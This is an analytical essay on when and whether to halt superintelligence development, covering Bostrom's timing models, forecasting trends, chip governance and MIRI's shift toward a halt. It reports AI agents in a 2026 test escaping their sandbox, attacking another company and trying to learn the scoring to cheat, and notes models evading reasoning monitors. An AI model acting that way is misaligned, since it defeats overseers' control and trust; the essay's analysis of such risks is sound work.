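Russell, Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like a risky operation for severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

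His first model allows only two choices, launching now or never. He assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If *P* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *P*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *P* is below about 97%.

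The limit is so high because the assumed gain is so large. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The rule also doesn't cover launching later, so it is an argument against a permanent ban but not against a halt that eventually ends, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares want.

### How long should people wait?

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk from AI by a fixed fraction each year. With a 10% reduction, for example, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year. Meanwhile, 2.5% of people die each year. The table shows the wait that maximises their life expectancy.

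| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now | 99% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 58 years |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

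The longest halts are justified when the risk is very high and falls slowly. A shorter wait is enough if the risk falls fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, while a long wait is hard to justify if the risk hardly falls at all, since people die in the meantime for little reduction in risk.

Bostrom then makes three adjustments to the model. If people care 3% less about each later year, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies a wait of 29 years instead of none, because the distant centuries they might gain count for less. Caution also lengthens the wait, and most people are cautious enough to refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. A better quality of life after launch shortens the wait. With all three adjustments, if the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, even a fairly cautious person does best to launch when the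 chance that everyone dies is still about 21%.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before that point, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve. Those 16 months cut the risk by almost half, whereas 16 months at the earlier rate would cut it by less than 7%.

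If the risk today is 20%, the best pause in this scenario is about nine months. If people could also speed up development, they would do best to get the system immediately and then pause for 16 months, an approach Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare this to catching a falling knife, since the timing has to be just right. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to get the timing right.

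A more basic problem is that all the danger in the model comes at launch, so developers can study a finished system for as long as they like without it harming anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could defeat the people studying it, so building one is already dangerous. Bostrom's late pause works only if developers can stop at a system that is advanced enough to teach them what they need but too weak to escape their control.

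He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. It could move the work to less careful countries or to the military. If better chips and algorithms accumulated during the pause, progress could be explosive once the pause ended. The pause could also become permanent, or leave behind a system of control that a future government abuses.

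A leading developer could avoid many of these problems by using its lead to pause for extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months. He is also open to the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed term, with inspectors. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### A simplified calculation

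A single rule captures most of the trade-off. It simplifies Bostrom's model, and the numbers below are illustrations, not his estimates.

Suppose a good outcome is so valuable that all that matters is the chance of reaching it. The risk *P* falls at a rate *r* each year. Waiting carries a yearly hazard *m*, which is the chance of losing the good outcome for some other reason. Another year of waiting therefore gains about *rP* and costs about *m*(1 − *P*), since the hazard matters only if the launch would have gone well. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

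*P*/(1 − *P*) = *m*/*r*

With *r* = 10% and *m* = 2.5%, this happens at *P* = 20%. Another year would then lower the risk by 2 percentage points (10% of 20%), which only offsets the 2 points lost by waiting (2.5% of 80%). A risk of 90% would take about 15 years to fall to 20%. Someone alive today would have about a 55% chance of benefiting from a launch then, compared with 10% from a launch now. A risk of 10% is already below the 20% launch point, so it doesn't justify waiting. But if *m* is only 0.1%, the launch point drops to about 1%, and a 10% risk justifies waiting about 23 years.

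| Risk now | Wait if *m* = 2.5% | Wait if *m* = 0.8% | Wait if *m* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 3 years | 23 years |
| 20% | None | 10 years | 30 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 19 years | 39 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 25 years | 45 years |
| 99% | 16 years | 26 years | 46 years |

All the waits in the table assume *r* = 10%. Once the risk is high, raising it further has little effect on the wait. Going from 90% to 99% adds only about a year, while cutting the hazard from 2.5% to 0.1% adds 30 years.

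The middle column is there because Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of those alive. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it has too many people dying early and too few dying late. At 0.8%, a 20% risk justifies a wait of about ten years instead of none. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

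The rule ignores the value of life before the launch, but including it, as Bostrom's formula does, lengthens the 15-year wait by only about four months. Other simplifications matter more. The rule assumes that the risk falls steadily, that everyone would share the benefits, and that someone can choose the launch date, which nobody can do in a race. It also leaves out the possibility that a halt could reduce *r* itself by keeping researchers away from more advanced systems. Nobody knows what *r* is, because there is no way yet to measure the risk from a system that does not exist.

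### Whose lives count?

The harm done by waiting depends heavily on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, the harm is mostly ordinary deaths, because people who die before the launch miss everything that follows. On the impersonal view, other people can still enjoy that future, so the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI add up to a little under 0.1% a year, close to the last column of the table.

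In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) works out what the impersonal view implies if potential lives count fully. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying the settlement of nearby galaxies by more than 10 million years. On his most conservative estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1% of the lives they could support, whereas extinction would lose all of them.

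*why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that extinction should carry so much weight. It identifies the 2003 essay as the foundation for judging AI by different standards from housing policy, medicine or war, and argues against using different standards.

The essay and the 2026 paper reach different conclusions because they count different people. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that someone concerned mainly with existing people should emphasise speed and weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe. *Superintelligence* made the same point in 2014. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, people alive now are likely to die within a century unless advanced technology saves them.

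In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a better view. He left the impersonal analysis for later work.

Even a little concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Those people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Most people probably care at least that much about what happens after they die, which is a strong reason not to base policy on the shortest waits in Bostrom's table.

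### Preferences, consent and distribution

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue and would refuse a large risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. Häggström also thinks the limits stated in Bostrom's paper let Bostrom disown its conclusions as "just the outcome of calculations" if anyone objects, and he dreads the paper reaching policymakers.

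Jan Kulveit made similar points in the online discussion. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that wanting one's children to have happy lives favours waiting, but wanting the same for one's parents favours speed. He accepted that others might quote the paper misleadingly, and said the same was true of much of his work.

Another commenter, habryka, argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, and that philosophers routinely work out what a view implies without adopting it. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out. Habryka is right about this, and even a small concern for survival lengthens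 the waits.

Häggström's other main objection is that a company that launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone, while a heart patient consents to his own operation. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, but not unanimous agreement, because requiring that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's comments to Kulveit defend the calculation but don't establish that anyone has the right to act on it. He said that an analysis can inform a decision no matter who ought to make it, and that the actual decision process will probably not be fully legitimate anyway.

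The model also assumes that everyone would get the longer life. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and a risk of even 1 in 50,000 would be too high to justify the launch. Bostrom treats who would gain most as outside the paper's scope and considers only how the best launch date differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, but this argument holds only if they would receive the treatment.

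The best time to launch can differ greatly from person to person. With *r* = 10%, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year would do best to launch at a risk of 50%, while a healthy 20-year-old whose yearly chance stayed at 0.07% would do best to wait until the risk was below 1%.

Another commenter pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable, because the model shows only that taking it raises life expectancy. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same.

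Several commenters also asked why superintelligence should be the only hope of a much longer life. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. In the paper, he suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of them could expect to live that long.

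### Where the books stand

Yudkowsky and Soares can justify a halt without counting future generations. With a risk of 99% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 36 years. Their plan depends less on steady progress than on smarter people eventually solving the problem. Suppose the risk stayed at 99% for 30 years and enhanced researchers then cut it to 20%. Even if 2.5% of people died each year in the meantime, someone alive today would have about a 38% chance of benefiting, compared with 1% from a launch now.

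If the risk were 20% today, the same 30-year wait would be much worse for existing people than launching now. At most 47% of them would live to see the launch, whereas launching now would give each of them an 80% chance of survival. On the person-affecting view, the case for a long halt therefore depends on the danger being very high and on the wait producing a solution.

Ord's beliefs support a longer delay than he recommends. His estimate of a 20% risk from superintelligence would justify a wait of about 30 years for someone who gives future generations as much weight as he does, if safety research lowered the risk by 10% a year. But other dangers may grow in the meantime. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) cites Ord among those who think humanity is in a "time of perils", when it will either become secure or perish. Bostrom's beliefs in 2014 also favoured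 delay, but both men doubted that anyone could stop the technology.

Tegmark and Russell give no probability, so only part of their position is clear. Both hoped to make the risk fall faster, Tegmark by paying for research and Russell by changing how people design AI. If they had halved the risk every year, existing people would have had reason to wait at most about five years, even if the risk started at 99%. Their remedies also didn't require people to settle whose lives count, because research that delays nothing does almost no harm to existing people. Superintelligence seemed decades away, so researchers could use that time without anyone having to agree to wait.

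## Which events between 2014 and 2025 made stopping seem necessary or possible?

Governments that want to halt AI development need a reason to do it and a way to enforce it. Between 2014 and 2025, the reason grew stronger as AI advanced faster than most experts expected, alignment research did not keep up, and more companies began competing to build it. A halt also came to look more practical because the best models now needed huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can find, and ChatGPT made AI a matter of public concern. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, so later events could not have influenced it, but events in 2026 help to show whether these trends were real.

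### Experts came to expect advanced AI much sooner

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts have repeatedly asked AI researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results, including those from a December 2024 round published in September 2026. The table also includes a similar survey from 2019, with the median taken from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

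| When researchers answered | Median year for even odds | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which presents the 2019 survey, reports that researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076. The date then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Tegmark, Russell and Ord all wrote their books before this change.

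*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the survey Bostrom had used in 2014, in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050. Researchers now give about the same dates. The comparison is rough, because the 2014 question set a lower bar and went to different people. But it suggests that Bostrom's reason for favouring a mild remedy was not that his experts thought superhuman machines were a century off, though they did think there was more time left than researchers think today.

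I wouldn't lean on any single date in the table.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in 2024. About 10% of the recipients replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the median answer was 2098. That date has also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

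Progress since then has mostly been faster than forecast. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

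The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a forecast that missed even sooner. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research, although its respondents were largely junior AI professionals who already expected fast progress. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far. The experts who underestimated progress in 2026 still gave 2050 as their median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work,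 assuming it arrives this century. Their error over eight months is a reason to give their later dates less weight, but it does not prove that those dates are also too late.

Advocates of a halt cite the pace of AI progress. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect AI to surpass the smartest humans, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s, and argue that the world is unprepared. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, and their argument doesn't depend on one, because if nobody can build a superintelligence safely, that is as true in 2060 as in 2030.

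Shorter forecasts are also compatible with remedies milder than a halt. Suppose alignment needs 30 years of work at the 2016 pace. If superintelligence is 45 years away, nobody has to wait. If it is 18 years away, governments could delay it by 12 years, or donors could try to make the research 1.7 times as fast. A halt becomes necessary only if extra money and talent cannot speed up the research enough.

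### Alignment methods worked, but not well enough to trust

In 2014 nobody had a practical way to make a general-purpose AI do what people asked. By 2025 developers were training AI systems on human ratings, which produced assistants that usually followed instructions and refused many dangerous requests. AI systems could also often understand what people meant.

The method is much weaker where people cannot judge the answer. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that more capable systems can exploit this by producing false but convincing answers. They also point out that researchers can test large models only by trial and error, and that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. They estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, while investment in training the best models was tripling every year.

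In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises an investigation by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

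This is a real case of the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, though not the takeover they describe. Training had produced agents that pursued a good score instead of the task, apparently with no larger goal, and containment failed.

Developers' main protection against such behaviour is monitoring, in which a second AI reads an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans, and blocks anything dangerous. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that this protection is weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so the monitor has less to read. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that alignment is not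 solved and that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

Monitoring also has to cover more work each month. According to Inc. Russia, the institute's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that Claude models did most of the work on less than 1% of research tasks at Anthropic in February and on 26% by August, under human supervision. If AI systems write more code than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check it, and a mistake they miss could affect the next generation of models. The leaders concede that much of this data comes from the developers themselves, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress.

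AI researchers have also become more worried. AI Impacts asked them how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. These are guesses about something without precedent, but they come from a much wider group than the people who write books about AI risk.

Advocates of a halt argue mainly from the state of alignment. Barnett and Scher write that the field is on course to build superintelligence with little or no understanding of how it works and no robust way to steer it. The 2026 evidence supports the claim that alignment is unsolved, but it does not show whether researchers could solve it in time by studying failures like the one in July, which did no irreversible damage and taught them a good deal. According to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who helped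 to develop training on human ratings, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Supporting such a pause means taking the problem just as seriously, but assuming that people can recognise when they have made enough progress.

### One prominent laboratory became a race

When Bostrom wrote, the best-known laboratory trying to build general AI was DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Barnett and Scher name all three as companies explicitly trying to build AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. By 2025 Chinese companies were close behind, and the American and Chinese governments both treated AI as a source of national power.

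This was roughly the reverse of what Bostrom had hoped for. He wanted projects to merge or cooperate. In his race model, with the numbers used earlier, increasing the number of ignorant teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%. It is particularly discouraging that people who worried about safety founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, because in this case their shared concern led to more competitors instead of a joint project.

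Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he accused both of recklessly racing to build systems they could not fully control or understand. The heads of the two companies then backed a slower pace, but Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was not enough. According to SMARTmania, he said that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, since any of them could simply stop.

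Irving is right that a company can stop, but its competitors would probably continue. Halt advocates therefore cite competition as a reason for a treaty instead of voluntary restraint. The same reasoning supports much milder rules, provided they bind everyone. If every developer had to spend six months testing a new model, none would fall behind its rivals by testing. But this rule would be worth having only if the tests could show that a model was safe. Competition by itself is therefore a reason for common rules, and it becomes a reason for a halt when nobody knows what those rules should require.

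It has also inspired the opposite proposal. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario, based partly on writing by Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States races ahead with a national project and uses its lead to control AI worldwide. They see a high risk in this scenario of losing control of AI, of war, and of a permanent authoritarian regime. But a government may still prefer this approach if it fears a rival more than it fears AI.

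### Chips gave governments something to count

In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom, on two gaming graphics cards. In 2014 Bostrom thought a small team might suddenly discover the right program for AI, and he saw little prospect of influencing hardware. A treaty against such a team would have been nearly unenforceable, because no inspector could have found a project as small as AlexNet.

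By 2025 training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips, made by very few suppliers. Even if a government hid the building that housed them, it would struggle to hide the electricity supply. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker with its own diesel generators, could power about 10,000 advanced chips. Running them continuously would take roughly one tanker of fuel a day. Running 200,000 chips would take 20 tankers a day, which satellites or spies would presumably notice.

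Chips are also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, who researches the subject, says that anyone can copy algorithms and data, whereas a chip can be in only one place and two people cannot use it fully at the same time. When he gave the interview, he thought that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time, so regulators could plausibly talk to all of them.

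Splitting training among ordinary computers would not get around this yet. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run spread over separate sites reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it still used specialised chips. Training a leading model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

None of this favours a halt over other kinds of control. Heim had in mind licences that would let developers use large numbers of chips if they followed good practice. Plan A, the managed slowdown that Astral Codex Ten defends, would eventually let the United States and China switch off chips in each other's data centres, but it would allow AI to improve under a gradually rising limit. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments at least build what they call an off switch, the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI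 work, before they agree whether to use it. This seems sensible even for someone who thinks a halt will probably be unnecessary, as long as the people who control the switch do not abuse it.

The opportunity may not last. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends make the same result 3.5 times cheaper each year. In 2025, the chips for a 100,000-chip training run cost about $3 billion. If both trends continued, the chips for the same result would cost about $5.7 million in 2030 and $11,000 in 2035.

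The calculation shows how a project that needs a small city's worth of electricity could shrink to something a wealthy hobbyist could afford. It doesn't give a date for the danger, because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would take. The interview with Heim likewise gives an estimate of a decade or two before training very capable systems on a home computer becomes possible. Leading companies have stopped publishing their best algorithms, which might extend that period a little.

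AI that can do AI research would weaken chip limits further because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and copies are easy to distribute. They conclude that stopping gets harder every month. This is a good argument for tracking chips soon, whichever remedy governments choose later, but a halt that depends on chip limits would have to achieve its purpose before those limits stop working.

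### Many people are afraid, but fear is not support for a ban

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave ordinary people direct experience of capable AI. This matters because elected governments are unlikely to impose a halt on a profitable industry unless voters care. Barnett and Scher want a halt "if and when" there is political will.

In October 2025, a month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% said the same about people losing control of AI as it advanced. Random error for a sample of that size is only two or three percentage points, but a single poll doesn't measure how much opinion had changed since ChatGPT's release.

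These questions also don't measure whether people want the government to slow or ban AI. People can think a disaster is likely without wanting a particular policy, or without giving it much thought. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The public also expects slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability. The median member of the public said 2037, and experts said 2030. Someone who fears AI but thinks dangerous systems are far off has little reason to demand a treaty this year.

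AI researchers are divided when asked more directly about pace. AI Impacts asked them which global speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the following five years. In the 2024 round, 34% chose something slower than the current pace, 34% something faster and 29% the current pace. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety, so safety research, Tegmark's remedy, still had the broadest support among researchers.

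A survey from October 2026 looks more favourable to stopping. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, nearly 40% of whom thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. Sandle (2026) appears to describe the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. If so, at least a tenth wanted to stop. But with only 103 answers, the random error is about ten percentage points, and the questions differ too much from those of AI Impacts to measure a change.

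Public attention is therefore the weakest of the five causes. It made a halt easier to propose and may have helped win sponsors for the bills in Britain and the United States, but it would equally help a politician who wanted audits, licences or compensation for lost jobs.

### The same events led others to different remedies

Several prominent people saw fast progress, unsolved alignment, racing companies and concentrated chip supplies, and did not ask for a halt. Their proposals suggest that the events alone did not make stopping the obvious answer.

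*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence. A country that rushes to build a superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of the system, and could dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. A government that expects this may decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation.

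They would stabilise it by having countries make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They also want governments to track chips, protect the most powerful models from theft by terrorists, and manufacture more chips at home. They dismiss voluntary pauses by companies because they think such pauses cannot change how governments compete.

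Deterrence has one clear advantage over a halt. A leader who thinks alignment will be easy has no reason of his own to sign a ban, but may still fear a rival's well-controlled superintelligence enough to sabotage it. However, deterrence requires countries to be able to see and sabotage one another's projects. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to keep out terrorists but not rival governments, and they rate the risk of war as high. Deterrence also depends on data centres being large and visible, so it would weaken for the same reasons as a treaty based on chips.

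Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, including Russell and fellow deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, prefer rules that take effect when AI reaches particular capabilities. They accept that people disagree about how fast AI will advance, so they want strict requirements that start automatically if progress is rapid and relax if it is slow.

Companies would begin by making "if-then" commitments, which specify what they will do if a model shows a dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help someone make a pandemic pathogen until certain safeguards are in place. Governments would later turn the best commitments into standards for everyone and require developers to show that their systems are safe. Governments should also be ready to pause development of exceptionally capable systems until adequate protections exist.

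This plan avoids giving up useful AI before anyone has evidence of danger, but it relies on people noticing the danger in time. Bengio and colleagues admit that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they ask for large safety margins. AISI reports a decline in monitoring, which makes those margins more important. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the last warning may come too late to act on. The choice between the two remedies depends largely on whether dangerous abilities appear gradually, which the events up to 2025 did not settle.

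Another response is to strengthen society's defences and leave AI development largely alone. Barnett and Scher discuss one version, defensive acceleration, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described in 2023. It means investing heavily in technologies that protect against harmful uses of AI. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against.

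Systems that act without permission are a further difficulty. Stronger defences might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but a superintelligence would be much harder to defend against, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should test how well society could withstand one.

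## Did the authors change their minds, or did different authors write the last book?

The latest of the five books proposes the most drastic remedies, and its authors, Yudkowsky and Soares, are the most pessimistic of the six. The remedies could have become more drastic without anyone changing their mind, if the pessimists took longest to write a popular book. One way to test this is to check what Yudkowsky and Soares recommended around 2014 and what the other four authors recommend now.

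### What Yudkowsky wanted in 2014

Yudkowsky first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. According to MIRI's (2024) history of its own strategy, he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to speed up its arrival, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that by the time Yudkowsky began publishing with Bostrom, around 2008, his excitement about AI had turned to terror.

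So Yudkowsky was already frightened well before 2014. He seems not to have published a numerical estimate of the risk that year, so the best evidence of his outlook is his work at the time. Wei Dai, who had argued with him about strategy since 2004, looks back on those debates in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). According to Wei Dai, MIRI's plan in about 2013 was to build a "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an aligned superintelligence, that was powerful enough to alter the world.

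Some commenters on the post dispute this. One of them, habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembers the plan as making technical progress, building a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. Another, Steven Byrnes, understood the argument for building a Friendly AI to be that it was a very bad plan but every other plan was worse.

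On any of these accounts, Yudkowsky expected disaster by default but had enough hope in alignment research to spend his time on it. He also knew of Wei Dai's proposal, close to his own present remedy, to delay AI while embryo selection or cloning produced more geniuses, who could then work on alignment. Yudkowsky had considered putting human enhancement first and mildly rejected it. If he had written a popular book in 2014, it would probably have asked for alignment research, as Bostrom's did.

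### From stalled research to a call for a halt

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new way to build AI that would be easier to align, hoping to avoid the usual way of training neural networks. Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020) that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares did not know whether they had done it badly, whether the problem was that hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong.

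The failure of MIRI's favourite approach is fairly weak evidence that alignment is out of reach. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, and the approach was unusual. A reader of the institute's later strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The reader added that physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest existed. But MIRI's leaders already thought poorly of most other approaches to alignment, and now the one they had believed in most had failed.

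In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked incredibly grim and "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone". MIRI was still looking for a plan it could believe in, and it did not make halting AI its goal until 2023. Its leaders had largely lost hope in research for more than two years without campaigning to stop AI, so pessimism about alignment was evidently not enough to make them call for a halt.

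Yudkowsky made it publicly on 29 March 2023, in an article for TIME. He had declined to sign an open letter for a six-month pause because it was "asking for too little to solve it", although he thought six months would be better than nothing. Long extracts from the article appear in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He wanted:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces
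- the shutdown of all large groups of AI chips, and tracking of every chip sold
- a ceiling on the compute used to train any system, which would fall as algorithms improved
- a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, half the time between the first ideas about AI and the systems of 2023.

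Most of the 2025 remedy is already in this article. The book and its draft treaty added numerical limits, an international agency and a ban on research into better algorithms. The article had instead proposed lowering the ceiling on computing power to offset better algorithms.

MIRI changed its strategy in the same year and explained why in January 2024. It had long thought a technical solution more likely than an international agreement, despite slow technical progress, because an agreement seemed so obviously difficult. But it wrote that "our hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined", partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. It still thought a policy campaign was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it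 knew of was even less likely to work.

Lisa, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She argued that MIRI could contribute more through medium- to long-term research, including work on safety standards that regulators could use. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing AI companies than from regulation. She had the same information as her colleagues, so the events of 2023 did not make their conclusion inevitable.

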